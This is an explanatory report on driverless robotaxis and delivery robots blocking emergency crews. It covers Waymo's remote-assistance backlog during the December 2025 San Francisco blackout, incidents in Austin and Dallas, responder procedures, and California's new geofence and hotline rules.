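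The incidents show how long it took to clear the car, which gives only a rough idea of how long the remote assistant spent understanding the problem. In San Francisco in 2023, remote staff took more than two minutes to get a Waymo away from a fire station and five minutes to get a Cruise car off a hose. In Austin, a police officer had to drive the car.

On 31 March, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry. He accepted in his letter that remote assistants "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important safeguard.

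### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo detected the first dark traffic lights at about noon. Firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic to make room for the crews coming behind them.

Waymo's cars mostly coped for several hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling some of them back to the depot because its own buildings had lost power, but it kept carrying passengers. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that at around 5 p.m. the cars' requests for help rose well above their usual level. Cars waiting for an answer stood still at dark junctions and added to the traffic jams.

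City dispatchers sent an ambulance towards Natoma and 7th streets at 5:14 p.m., and a disabled Waymo blocked it on the way. Staff called the company's hotline at 5:28 to have the car moved, and called again at 5:55 to ask when the field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The filing doesn't describe the patient's condition or explain why the crew couldn't find another route. Traffic was bad across the city, so the car may not have caused all of the delay.

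A second emergency overlapped with this one. At 5:32 p.m., firefighters were on their way to a fire in Chinatown. The first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo fully blocking Grant Avenue delayed another. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. While the dispatcher waited, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, at 5:46 that one of her cars was keeping a fire truck from "an active fire", according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

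Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The same dispatchers also answer emergency calls from the public, and they received about 40 per cent more of those than on an average day.

Waymo stopped carrying passengers at about 5:55 p.m., nearly an hour after the surge in requests began. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to the depots in waves. But the city received the most reports of stuck cars between 6 and 8 p.m. Ending the rides did not clear the streets, because each car still had to find somewhere to park or return to a depot through the same dark junctions. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana texted Lurie that the places he had listed were clear, and apologised that nobody had told him sooner.

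### Why so many cars needed help at once

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But cars sometimes sent an assistant a request to confirm that they could go. Waymo had introduced these checks when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

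Remote assistance relies on cars needing help at different times. If a fleet averages 1,000 unrelated requests an hour, the hourly total will usually vary by only about 30 by chance, so a company can plan its staffing quite precisely. A blackout gives hundreds of cars the same reason to ask for help at the same moment. "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," Koopman said of cars that stop and wait for help, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

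A queue of requests can grow quickly. In this example, the 70 assistants are real, but the other figures are assumptions. If each request takes 30 seconds, one assistant can handle 120 an hour and all 70 can handle 8,400. If 1,500 cars each send ten requests an hour, 15,000 requests arrive in the first hour, leaving a backlog of 6,600. The assistants would need another 47 minutes to clear it, even if no new requests came in.

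This simple model overstates the wait because a backlog of 6,600 is more than four requests per car, and a car waiting for an answer is unlikely to send another. In a more realistic model, each car has only one open request at a time and drives for five and a half minutes between an answer and its next request. With no queue, each car would still send ten requests an hour.

Once all the assistants are busy, they give 140 answers a minute between them, so giving each of the 1,500 cars one answer takes 10.7 minutes. Each car spends 5.5 of those minutes driving, half a minute being helped and the remaining 4.7 waiting in the queue. At any moment, about 660 cars are waiting.

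The next table varies the assumptions. Waymo reported that 829 of its cars drove in the blackout area at some point that day, so some cases use that number.

| Invented case | Answers possible per hour | Average wait in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 829 cars, 70 assistants, 30 seconds a request | 8,400 | A few seconds |
| 1,500 cars, 70 assistants, 30 seconds a request | 8,400 | 4.7 minutes |
| 829 cars, 70 assistants, 60 seconds a request | 4,200 | 5.3 minutes |
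| 829 cars, 35 assistants, 30 seconds a request | 4,200 | 5.8 minutes |
| 1,500 cars, 70 assistants, 30 seconds a request, half as many requests per car | 8,400 | A few seconds at most |

With 829 cars, the assistants can only just keep up. If questions take twice as long to answer, or if half the staff are busy with cars in other cities, the average wait rises from seconds to more than five minutes. Waymo's 70 assistants served the whole country. A modest change in conditions could therefore explain why the system worked all afternoon and then failed at about 5 p.m., as it got dark.

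Five minutes is a long wait at an emergency. Under the break-even rule, with the invented figures for an active scene, the car should stop waiting and try to move after two minutes.

In a real queue, one request for help can also lead to others, because a car waiting at a junction blocks the cars behind it, and some of those may be robotaxis that then request help too. Smith noticed in pictures from that Saturday that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, and an assistant who deals with one car at a time would struggle to work out the order.

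William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that Waymo could have avoided the jams by letting its cars cross without asking a remote assistant. Removing that check would have been reckless if assistants often told cars to wait, but if they nearly always approved, the check added very little safety and caused a lot of trouble. Waymo's filing to the commission doesn't include the refusal rate.

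### The city's account and Waymo's

Waymo told the commission that its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. These stops involved 829 cars, an average of nearly two stops each. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, both incorrectly reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

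More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA counted at least 63 retrievals. Waymo's spokesman told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two more. The two counts are close, and they include some cars that had parked out of the way of traffic.

Waymo warned that the 1,593 stops do not measure its effect on traffic, since some had ordinary causes such as a congested merge. The caution is fair, and a two-minute stop on an empty side street also counts the same as a half-hour stop in front of a fire station. But the company withheld the length and location of the stops, which would have helped to show how much they affected traffic.

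Waymo's and SFMTA's accounts differ most on emergency crews. Waymo said it could not speculate about the crews' experience and knew of two cases in which they had moved a car. SFMTA found at least four such cases, including some in which the car was blocking buses or general traffic, and described three emergency responses that Waymos had disrupted. In all, the city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport, and one bus or tram was 41 minutes late.

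The city acknowledged weaknesses in its data. Most of the 42 incidents came from calls to 311, the city's non-emergency line, and the rest from emergency calls and staff reports. These records were not designed for this purpose, and the city couldn't fully separate the cars' effects from the blackout's. Busy staff also had little time to record incidents, so the true number is probably higher. However, the times given for the ambulance and the Chinatown fire are specific, and nothing in Waymo's filing contradicts them.

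Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge" and argued that it raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules. This is hard to accept because the hotline had failed six months earlier, when there was no citywide power cut to blame. On 8 June 2025, city dispatchers made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

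### The companies' defence, and what Waymo changed

The companies' best argument for remote assistance is that their vehicles don't need it to avoid a crash. Aurora designs its trucks to pull off the road safely if no remote assistant responds, and Zoox says stale video can't cause a collision because the software won't act on advice that conflicts with what its sensors detect. A vehicle driven remotely would be in far more danger if it lost the connection at speed. Motional says each answer from an assistant can also become training data, so later vehicles may not need help in similar situations.

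Waymo told Markey that its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas over its first 127 million driverless miles. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and confirmed that it followed the industry's recommended practice.

This defence is convincing about crashes, but the problem during the blackout was cars getting in the way, which crash records don't include. Zoox comes closer to addressing that problem. It monitors how busy its assistants are and, when they are stretched, can bring in more staff or make fewer robotaxis available, as Waymo could have done at 5 p.m.

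Waymo has since made several changes. An internal alert now warns the company of a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights, and it can mark an area as having a blackout so that cars there send fewer requests. Reducing requests is probably the most useful change, because in the worked example, halving them helps the 1,500 cars as much as doubling the staff would.

At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's incident response manager, Sam Cooper, accepted "full responsibility for the communication gaps". Cooper said the company had improved its staffing for large incidents but could not say how many people it had added. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* (2026) reported that Waymo also promised a line that would always be open during large events. State law now requires operators to connect a first responder with a human within 30 seconds.

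Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed the hotline that emergency crews call. It has since given hotline staff more training and set up a triage system. Triage could help a lot even without more staff. With 70 assistants each taking 30 seconds per request, one becomes free about every half second, so a car blocking an ambulance could get help almost immediately if Waymo moved it to the front of the queue. Waymo would first have to know which car was blocking the ambulance, either from the car's siren detection or from a crew that could get through by phone.

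Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, thought Waymo's support was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. San Francisco has to plan for a major earthquake, which could cut off mobile phone service as well as power. Waymo's four assistance centres can take over from one another if one fails, but none can reach a car that has lost its connection. The company says such a car can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. After an earthquake, it might have to find one among fallen wires and blocked streets while thousands of people try to leave by the same roads.

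## Moving a stopped robotaxi and keeping others away

If remote staff can't get a stopped robotaxi moving, someone at the scene, often a police officer or firefighter, has to move it. The companies publish instructions for this, but most of the steps require company staff on the phone, so a crew that can't get through has few options.

### The responder's procedure

Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) covers its electric Jaguars, which have ordinary driving controls. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) covers a vehicle with identical front and back ends and no steering wheel.

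| Step | Waymo Jaguar | Zoox robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the vehicle | White car with sensors on the roof and bodywork; the number plate identifies the individual car | Front and rear look the same; number plate at one or both ends |
| Make sure it won't drive off | Open a door and leave it open | Call Zoox to confirm; green lights on the service panel mean the software is driving |
| Reach the company | Hotline, scannable code on the side windows, or buttons on the steering wheel | Hotline or an intercom on the doors |
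| Disengage the software | Waymo's staff authorise manual mode | Only Zoox's remote or field staff can do it |
| Drive it away | Use the normal controls | No controls for a responder to use |
| Tow or push it | Flatbed truck, or any suitable means in an emergency | Flatbed truck, or push bumpers if no Zoox staff are there |

A caller to Waymo's hotline has to identify the car by its number plate or location, and it is easy to make a mistake at night with several identical white cars in a queue. The steering-wheel buttons avoid this, because pressing one makes Waymo's staff call that car.

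A Waymo can't drive itself while a door is open. This protects a firefighter leaning into the cabin, but it also means that a remote assistant can't send the car forward until somebody shuts the door.

Reaching the company can be the slowest part of moving a stopped robotaxi, as San Francisco's dispatchers found during the December 2025 blackout. Austin officials told NHTSA at a meeting that reaching Waymo's remote staff had sometimes taken longer than the two minutes or so that a car blocked an ambulance in March, according to AI Directory's summary of a WIRED report.

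Waymo's staff can then ask callers to prove who they are. The company has good reason to check, since a thief could otherwise call and ask for a car, perhaps with a passenger in it. But a badge number read over the phone is weak proof unless staff can look it up. The car's cameras may well show a uniform and a patrol car, which is better evidence and takes almost no time to collect.

The gear selector and parking brake don't respond until Waymo's staff authorise manual mode, so even an experienced driver can't move the car. Waymo suggests trying to change gear to check whether manual mode is on.

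If a Zoox can't move under its own power, it needs a tow truck. The tow crew has to chock the wheels, attach straps near the wheels at one end, put a skate under each tyre and winch the vehicle onto the truck. Even Zoox's field staff can't release the parking brake. Towing will rarely be quick enough for an ambulance stuck behind the vehicle.

Both companies accept that a crew may have to push the vehicle. Waymo tells responders who can't reach the company to use "appropriate means" to get the car off the road, and warns that this will probably damage the sensors. Zoox mentions push bumpers, the reinforced bars on the front of many patrol cars, but its vehicle weighs 2,650 kilograms. If the brakes lock all four wheels, pushing it across dry asphalt takes about 18 kilonewtons of force, or 70 per cent of its weight. A lighter patrol car would probably spin its wheels before the Zoox moved.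 A fire engine weighs several times as much as a Zoox and could probably push it.

Even putting a driver in the seat may sometimes not be enough to move a stopped robotaxi. In October 2025, a Waymo in Austin entered a fire scene, backed over a hose and stayed stuck after the hose filled with pressurised water, The Austin Chronicle reported.

Zoox's remote operators can play recorded messages through a loudspeaker on the outside of the vehicle to warn people that it is about to move, or to tell them that it won't and that they can approach. Competitors could usefully copy this feature, because an officer standing in front of a stopped robotaxi needs to know whether it is about to move.

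### Training

Officials from four cities told PERF, a police research group, that vehicles and operating procedures differ from company to company. For example, officers can learn to look for the buttons on a Waymo's steering wheel, but a Zoox has no steering wheel. Waymo also now publishes separate guides for its Jaguar and Ojai models.

Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person at over 150 agencies, up from 2,500 people in August 2023. In December 2025, it launched a free online course with GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices (GHSA, 2025). The course explains how Waymo's cars react to emergency vehicles and how responders can approach a car, free its passengers or disconnect its battery. It ends with a quiz and a certificate.

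An online course can reach small agencies that Waymo's trainers would never visit, but an officer may need the training only once, perhaps a year later. Preparation also varies between cities. In March, shortly after Waymo started service in San Antonio, Dallas and Houston, The Texas Tribune (2026) asked Texas cities how they had prepared. San Antonio's police and fire departments had received training and quick-reference guidance, while Dallas was still working out its protocols.

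### Austin, 1 March 2026

The first emergency call about the shooting on West Sixth Street came at 1:58 a.m. Roger Patterson, a commander in the Austin-Travis County ambulance service, told a city council meeting in April that a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street about eight minutes later (roughly 2:06) and blocked an ambulance.

Axios timed the steps in a bystander's video, which runs nearly two minutes and covers most of what happened next. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned the code on the car. About 30 seconds later he could get in, and it took nearly another minute to disengage the software and drive away.

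Before that, the car had inched forward as the patrol car pulled up behind it, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*. Waymo designs its cars to pull over for a police car flashing its lights behind them and to stay put until the traffic stop ends. The officer's arrival may therefore have been another reason the software kept the car still, though nobody has confirmed this.

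Reports of the length of the blockage range from about one minute to just under three.

| Account | Length | What it seems to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Axios' *Scoop*, published in April | About a minute | How long the car blocked the street |
| Axios, first report | At least a minute | From the officer contacting Waymo to the car leaving |
| The Texas Tribune, from the video | About a minute and a half | From the officer's arrival to a clear road |
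| Austin officials, in AI Directory | About two minutes | How long the car blocked the ambulance |
| Waymo, in Axios | Under three minutes | The whole episode |

Most of these figures are consistent because they are measured from different starting points. One minute is too short for the whole blockage, since the video shows the car for 30 seconds before the officer arrived, and he needed about 90 seconds to move it. The car had also stopped before the video began, so two to three minutes is the best estimate.

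The ambulance driver took another route instead of waiting for the officer to finish. Captain Christa Stedman, a spokesperson for the ambulance service, acknowledged that the car had "briefly" interfered with one ambulance's access, but said this had no significant impact on patient care or the overall response. Her judgement deserves weight because the service had no obvious reason to protect Waymo. Nobody has published how much time the detour added.

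A second blockage got much less attention and may have been worse. A few minutes after the first, firefighters who had set up an ambulance corridor between Sixth and Seventh streets found four or five Waymos queued at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. Battalion Chief Matt Holmes told the council meeting that police and firefighters spent several minutes trying to wave the cars south. The cars stayed there through several cycles of the traffic light and moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff.

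A police lieutenant told the same meeting that driverless cars in Austin obey traffic lights more reliably than they obey officers. That may explain why hand signals failed, but not why the cars stayed still while the traffic lights changed several times. Something else probably kept them there, such as the emergency lights around them or a route that led towards the scene.

If the lights had a 90-second cycle, three cycles would have taken four and a half minutes, longer than the whole blockage on Nueces Street. The city's public assurances about patient care concerned the car on Nueces Street, and nobody has given a figure for the ambulances held up at Guadalupe. Moving several cars by hand would also have been slow, since one officer taking 90 seconds per car would have needed seven and a half minutes to clear five.

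Five council members invited Waymo to the council meeting, but it did not attend. The company said it had already privately briefed all five members' offices, more than 15 city officials and senior state officials. Shweta Shrivastava, a Waymo product director, told Axios that a public forum was "probably not the most effective way to really get into the details".

Shrivastava is probably right that engineers and fire chiefs would get more done if they met directly. But Waymo called its account of the night confidential, so the public still doesn't know why the cars at Guadalupe Street didn't respond to the officers. Texas law largely bars cities from regulating driverless vehicles, and a public meeting was one of the few ways the council could press for an answer.

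### Dallas and the badge number

On 28 May, a gas explosion destroyed an apartment building in the Oak Cliff area of Dallas and killed three people. Deputy Constable Jonathan Banda found an empty Waymo sideways in a street that fire crews were using. KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) describes body-camera footage in which Banda repeatedly told the car to go forward and reached in to grab the steering wheel before a Waymo assistant spoke through the car's speakers.

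Banda told the assistant there was a fire round the corner and the car had to move immediately. "One second," the assistant replied. More than 30 seconds later, the assistant said the system seemed to have a problem. Banda offered to drive the car himself, but the assistant wanted his badge number and agency before releasing it. Banda urged him to hurry, and soon drove the car out of the street. The encounter lasted about three and a half minutes.

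Banda may have reached the wrong team, since DeLatte reported that he pressed a button for rider support, which is for passengers. Waymo's ordinary assistants are supposed to pass first responders on to its Event Response Team, so the officer who scanned the code in Austin may have had a shorter route to someone who could help. An officer who has never seen the guide will naturally press whatever button he finds, so companies should connect every button quickly to someone who can release the car.

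Waymo disputes that its car was in the way. It said the car was yielding to other traffic partway through a three-point turn when Banda approached, and that the street stayed clear and other vehicles passed "unimpeded". Both accounts could be partly right, since a gap that lets cars through can be too narrow for a fire engine. Banda said that another engine, carrying hoses the crews needed, was coming down the street just as Waymo released the car to him. If so, the car may not have delayed that engine, but it could well have if the call had lasted another minute.

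The identity check would be the easiest part of this delay to fix. The assistant could release the car first and take the badge number afterwards. This would slightly increase the risk of theft, but a conspicuous car covered in cameras is hard to steal unnoticed. Waymo could also limit faster release to cars near a known emergency, where a false caller is less likely and a delay does more harm.

### Redwood City and the TechCrunch investigation

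In August 2025, a robotaxi got stuck near a grass fire outside Redwood City, south of San Francisco, and nobody could redirect it. Senator Cortese's office reported in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* that a highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it. The office was promoting a bill on driverless cars, so it had a reason to choose a striking case.

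A recording that TechCrunch obtained through a public records request appears to concern the same fire. In it, a Waymo remote assistance worker tells an emergency dispatcher that the highway patrol has turned all the traffic around, but that the Waymo can't make the turn. The worker wanted officers at the scene to drive the car away, according to The Verge Today's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters*. In Austin and Dallas, police had instead asked Waymo for help with its cars.

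TechCrunch's *Who's driving Waymo's self-driving cars?*, published on 25 March 2026, identified six cases in which responders took over a robotaxi, at least two of them at active crime scenes. The six include the Austin shooting and a California wildfire, which is probably the Redwood City case. The Dallas takeover came two months after the article and would bring the count to at least seven.

### Police as roadside assistance

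Critics complain that public emergency crews have become Waymo's version of AAA, the American motoring association that rescues stranded drivers, according to The Machine Herald's *Waymo Robotaxis Force First Responders Into Roadside Assistance Role* (2026), an AI-written summary of the TechCrunch investigation. Paige Ellis, one of the Austin council members who invited Waymo, similarly said contacting the company's remote staff was a poor use of police and ambulance crews' time during an emergency.

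Waymo's own roadside team does most of this work. By the company's count, first responders had to move only two cars during the San Francisco blackout. Six emergencies is also a small number for a company that was providing about 500,000 paid rides a week by April. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a transport safety group in Texas, pointed out after the Austin shooting that a system that lets a police officer get in and move the car "didn't exist four years ago".

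The small number is good evidence against the charge that Waymo routinely leaves its breakdowns to the police. It is less reassuring about the most important cases, in which an emergency crew needs the road immediately and Waymo's field staff are elsewhere in the city. Police also deal with human drivers who break down, but a human driver can usually follow an order to move. As long as robotaxis get stuck at emergency scenes, people there will have to move some of them.

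Waymo also replies that it trains responders and values their feedback. Training lets responders move a car faster, but it takes public employees' time. If each of the 35,000 people spent two hours on it, that would total 70,000 hours, or about 35 years of full-time work for one person. Agencies would have to repeat some of the training as staff left and vehicles changed. San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan said in July that she was drafting fees to recover the cost of unnecessary emergency calls and delays, according to The Voice of San Francisco (2026).

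### Emergency geofences

Keeping robotaxis away from a scene would spare crews most of the work of dealing with stopped ones. An emergency geofence is a boundary that officials send electronically to operating companies. Their driverless vehicles must then leave the area or stay out of it.

Austin had an informal version before the shooting, in which the city expected companies to set up a zone reaching about 1,000 feet (300 metres) around a major emergency. On 1 March the zone was not set up quickly, and Patterson said it was "significantly smaller" than expected. Halving the radius of a zone reduces its area to a quarter. Axios reported that Waymo has since expanded its "Avoid the Area" zone.

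A faster geofence might have prevented the blockage on Nueces Street. The car stopped there about eight minutes after the first emergency call, on its way to pick up a passenger near the shooting. Waymo could probably have turned it back by setting up the full zone within three or four minutes. People trying to leave a dangerous place often order rides, and each order can bring another robotaxi towards the ambulances. A geofence therefore has to stop pick-ups as well as through traffic, even though frightened passengers will have to walk further.

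The section of California's vehicle code that covers geofences, reproduced by FindLaw, took effect on 1 July 2026. Dispatchers, police officers and other first responders can issue a geofence message. The message can identify the area by street address, junction or coordinates, and must state how long the restriction will initially last. Officials can extend the restriction if the emergency continues.

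The law allows any commonly available means of communication, so a message could presumably be an email or a phone call. The company then has to draw the described area on its map and send it to its cars, and each car has to plan a new route. A dispatcher handling a mass shooting may be too busy to send the message, or may give the wrong junction. A car that has lost its connection won't receive the order.

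After an agency tells a company that it wants to send these messages, the company has 30 business days, about six weeks, to explain how. A town that waits until its first wildfire to ask may therefore have no way to send them during the fire.

### The two-minute rule

The law's best-known deadline gives a company two minutes to tell its fleet to leave or avoid an area. The law sets no deadline for the vehicles to finish leaving. People often misread the two-minute rule. Live in the Future (2026), a commentary site, describes it as giving vehicles 120 seconds to clear an area.

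An earlier draft of the California DMV's rule was stricter, defining the area as one where driverless vehicles could not operate until the agency that sent the message allowed them back. The department replaced this with a duty to issue the order, as the crossed-out and inserted text in its *Express Terms* (2026) shows. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department said it agreed with commenters who objected that the draft went further than the statute.

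The department announced the final rules in stronger language. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars may not enter the zone, those already inside must leave, and violations can lead to a company's permit being restricted or suspended. A company whose car stayed inside might argue that it met its duty by sending the order on time. The department will probably have to decide whether that is enough the first time a car blocks an ambulance inside a geofence.

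Two minutes is also long enough for a robotaxi at 25 miles an hour to travel 1.3 kilometres, so a car that was well outside a 300-metre zone when the official sent the message could be in the middle of it before the company had to act. To get out, the car could cover 300 metres in 27 seconds on a clear road. In traffic moving at walking pace, the same distance would take more than three and a half minutes, so the car could still be inside the zone over five and a half minutes after the message.

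### The 30-second rule

California's law also requires companies to answer their emergency line within 30 seconds. A remote human operator with an overview of all the company's cars on public roads must take the call. Every robotaxi must have a two-way voice link that lets a responder standing next to it reach the company within the same time. These requirements would prohibit a company from leaving dispatchers on hold, as Waymo did during the blackout.

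A company could answer a call within the 30-second limit and still take several minutes to release a car. In Dallas, the request for identification came more than half a minute after the assistant began talking to Banda. A limit on the time from the first call to the car moving would be closer to what crews need, though it would have to allow for cars with mechanical faults.

The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let a responder move it, or make it move as the responder directs. Because the law joins these options with "or", it is unclear whether one of them would be enough. An operator who could only immobilise a car could not clear the way for an ambulance stuck behind it. For cars that have a manual override, the law separately requires companies to give police and firefighters access to it in an emergency and to train them to use it. This requirement covers Waymo's Jaguars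 but does little to help responders move a Zoox, which has no manual controls.

### Since July 2026

The new rules had been in effect for three days when San Francisco held its Fourth of July fireworks. KQED (2026) reported that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours. Some ran out of battery in the traffic, and tow trucks had to remove them, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). Others blocked junctions near the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate Bridge.

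The jam that night shows why a geofence order has to come early, since a car ordered to leave in gridlock has nowhere to go. Officials would have needed to keep the cars out before the crowds arrived. Live in the Future took the night as proof that the geofence law can't work, but that goes too far without evidence that officials sent a geofence message and that Waymo failed to act on it.

The new law might not have let them, because it defines an emergency as "a sudden, unexpected occurrence" and a city plans a fireworks show months ahead. A crush or a fire in the crowd would qualify, but the cars would already be stuck by then.

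Representative Kevin Mullin announced a federal bill on 28 July that would address part of this problem. His AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would require every company to have a 24-hour hotline and a response plan, and would let local officials across the country issue geofences for major events as well as emergencies. San Francisco's mayor and fire chief support it. Waymo said it supports efforts to standardise how companies deal with first responders. The bill gives public agencies no money for the extra training, which Mullin acknowledged.

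There is little public evidence so far on whether California's deadlines have made a difference. San Francisco's crews were still complaining of blocked routes in July, but the rules had only just taken effect, and complaints don't measure how quickly a company answered its phone. The state could find out by recording, for every geofence, when the official sent the message, when the company ordered its fleet out, and when the last car left.

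## Delivery robots at emergency scenes

Delivery robots also obstruct emergency crews, though there is little public record of it. News reports and one fire chief's account describe at least six cases between September 2022 and June 2026, four of them in Hollywood. In theory, stopping is a better default for a delivery robot than for a robotaxi, because people can walk round a small machine or push it aside, but none of the six accounts mentions a responder pushing or lifting a robot out of the way.

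### Smaller, slower and more closely supervised

Many delivery robots move at about walking pace. Starship's robots reach 6 kilometres an hour, according to Taipei Times (2021). DoorDash's Dot is much bigger. It is five feet tall, weighs 350 pounds (159 kilograms) and can reach 20 miles an hour, according to Klebanov's *Meet Dot* (2025). Riverside, California, lets Dot travel at that speed only in bike lanes and limits it to 5 miles an hour on pavements, according to Mugglehead.

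At 5 miles an hour, Dot has about 400 joules of kinetic energy, compared with about 125,000 for a two-tonne car at 25 miles an hour. At full speed in a bike lane, Dot has a twentieth of the car's energy, which is still enough to hurt somebody badly.

One maker of delivery robots told ASME, an engineering society, that its robots use software and sensors from its driverless cars, including lidar. But a robot's sensors sit much lower than a car's, so a parked car can block their view of the road. In 1st Responder News' *Automated Delivery Robot disrupts Jersey City Fireground Activity*, Battalion Chief Richard Gorman of the Jersey City Fire Department warns that a robot may not detect a fire engine until the engine is already at the crossing.

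Remote staff are more closely involved with delivery robots than with robotaxis. In 2022, Serve Robotics had a remote operator monitor and assist its robots at every junction. The operator also took over if a robot couldn't find a way past an obstacle within 30 seconds, according to TechCrunch's *This robot crossed a line it shouldn’t have* (2022). The Korea Daily's *Troublesome delivery robots damage gardens, snarl streets* reported that Coco Robotics, a competitor, says its remote operators watch each robot in real time. Waymo's assistants, by contrast, wait for a car to send a request for help. Delivery robots are also easier to drive remotely because they are slow. A robot moving at 6 kilometres an hour covers only half a metre during a 300-millisecond signal delay.

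### Police tape at Hollywood High School

On 13 September 2022, police taped off the area around Hollywood High School in Los Angeles after a report of a shooting, which turned out to be a hoax. A Serve robot that had just finished a delivery came up to the tape. A cameraman lifted the tape, and the robot rolled through the scene past a group of officers, according to Gizmodo's *Food Delivery Robot Crashed a Crime Scene*.

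Serve told TechCrunch that a remote operator was driving the robot, having taken over because it was approaching a junction. The operator first stopped at the tape, but when bystanders lifted it, the operator thought they were waving the robot through. Under Serve's procedure, the operator should have found another route, and the company blamed "human error".

The operator mistook a cameraman's lifting of the police tape for permission to cross, which a cameraman has no authority to give. A person looking through a robot's cameras may have trouble identifying the people at a scene. Crossing a crime scene can also do harm without delaying anyone because, as Gorman points out, a robot's wheels can spoil footprints and other evidence.

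Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said the robot would never have crossed by itself, and that it "did the right thing; it stopped". He concluded that people make a lot of mistakes and that the company needed to rely more on AI. One incident is weak evidence for that conclusion. A robot that stayed at the tape would still have needed a person to find it another route home, and in Jersey City a robot later got past caution tape with no sign that a human had directed it to.

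### Fire crews and ambulances

In September 2025, a Serve robot was using a pedestrian crossing in Hollywood when a Los Angeles fire truck approached with its lights and siren on. The robot hesitated in the road and the truck had to stop for about five seconds, according to The Autopian's *Emergency Vehicles Should Be Equipped To Just Run Over Delivery Robots*. A robot moving at 6 kilometres an hour can get from the middle of a 12-metre-wide road to either kerb in under four seconds, so it could have cleared the road in less time than the truck spent waiting. Serve had an operator monitoring every junction in 2022, so somebody was presumably watching if that policy was still in place.

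Despite its title, the Autopian article says that driving over a robot is a bad idea, because the robot could jam under the axle and stop the emergency vehicle. It suggests, mostly as a joke, fitting fire engines with a curved plastic version of the cowcatcher on old steam trains.

On 23 January 2026, an ambulance taking a patient to hospital collided with a Coco delivery robot at Fountain and Western avenues, CBS News' *Ambulance collides with food delivery robot in Hollywood, no injuries reported* (2026) reported. A second ambulance had to finish the journey. The patient's injuries were not critical, according to KABC's *Ambulance carrying patient crashes into food delivery robot in Hollywood* (2026). Neither report explains how the collision happened or whether an operator was driving the robot. This is the only one of the six cases in which a robot is known to have delayed a patient,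 though nobody has published how long the delay lasted.

Gorman saw a delivery robot, apparently operated by Avride, obstruct firefighters at a fire in Jersey City in early 2026. The crew was lowering a 35-foot ladder while officers looked up to make sure the tip cleared the power lines. When one firefighter pointed out the robot on the ground, the officers stopped all movement. The robot made repeated three-point turns, looking for a way through, and left only after the crew had moved both the ladder and a hose.

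The crew had put up caution tape at chest height. According to Gorman, the robot's logistics manager said the robot would have recognised a traffic cone, which stands at the height its sensors cover, and stayed out. Crews could easily put a cone on each pavement leading to a fire, but they would have to remember to do it during their busiest minutes, so it would be better if the robots could detect tape.

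Gorman also found the remote override slow, because remote staff first try to work out how and why the robot got into trouble, when a firefighter only needs them to move it.

### Two police scenes in 2026

*Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident* (Landymore, 2026) describes two robots, apparently Serve's, that came face to face in April on a Hollywood pavement where about half a dozen police officers, firefighters and paramedics were helping a man in distress. One backed away after half a minute. The other stood less than a foot from the group for about three minutes and drove off only after the man had left on a stretcher. A man filming the scene said he would be arrested if he stood that close. He was probably right, since police can order a bystander to step back.

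In June, a DoorDash Dot robot making a delivery in Chandler, Arizona, approached a house where a SWAT team, a police unit that handles armed stand-offs, had used flash-bang explosives on a window. Police told the robot to turn round, according to KYMA's *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026). It didn't leave, and officers had to call a DoorDash technician to remove it, ClickOnDetroit's *DoorDash robot rolls up on SWAT standoff* (2026) reported.

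The operating company has said publicly who was controlling the robot in only one of the six cases, the one from 2022.

| Date | Place | Company | What happened | Who was in control | Known effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Sep 2022 | Hollywood | Serve | Crossed police tape | Remote operator | None recorded | TechCrunch |
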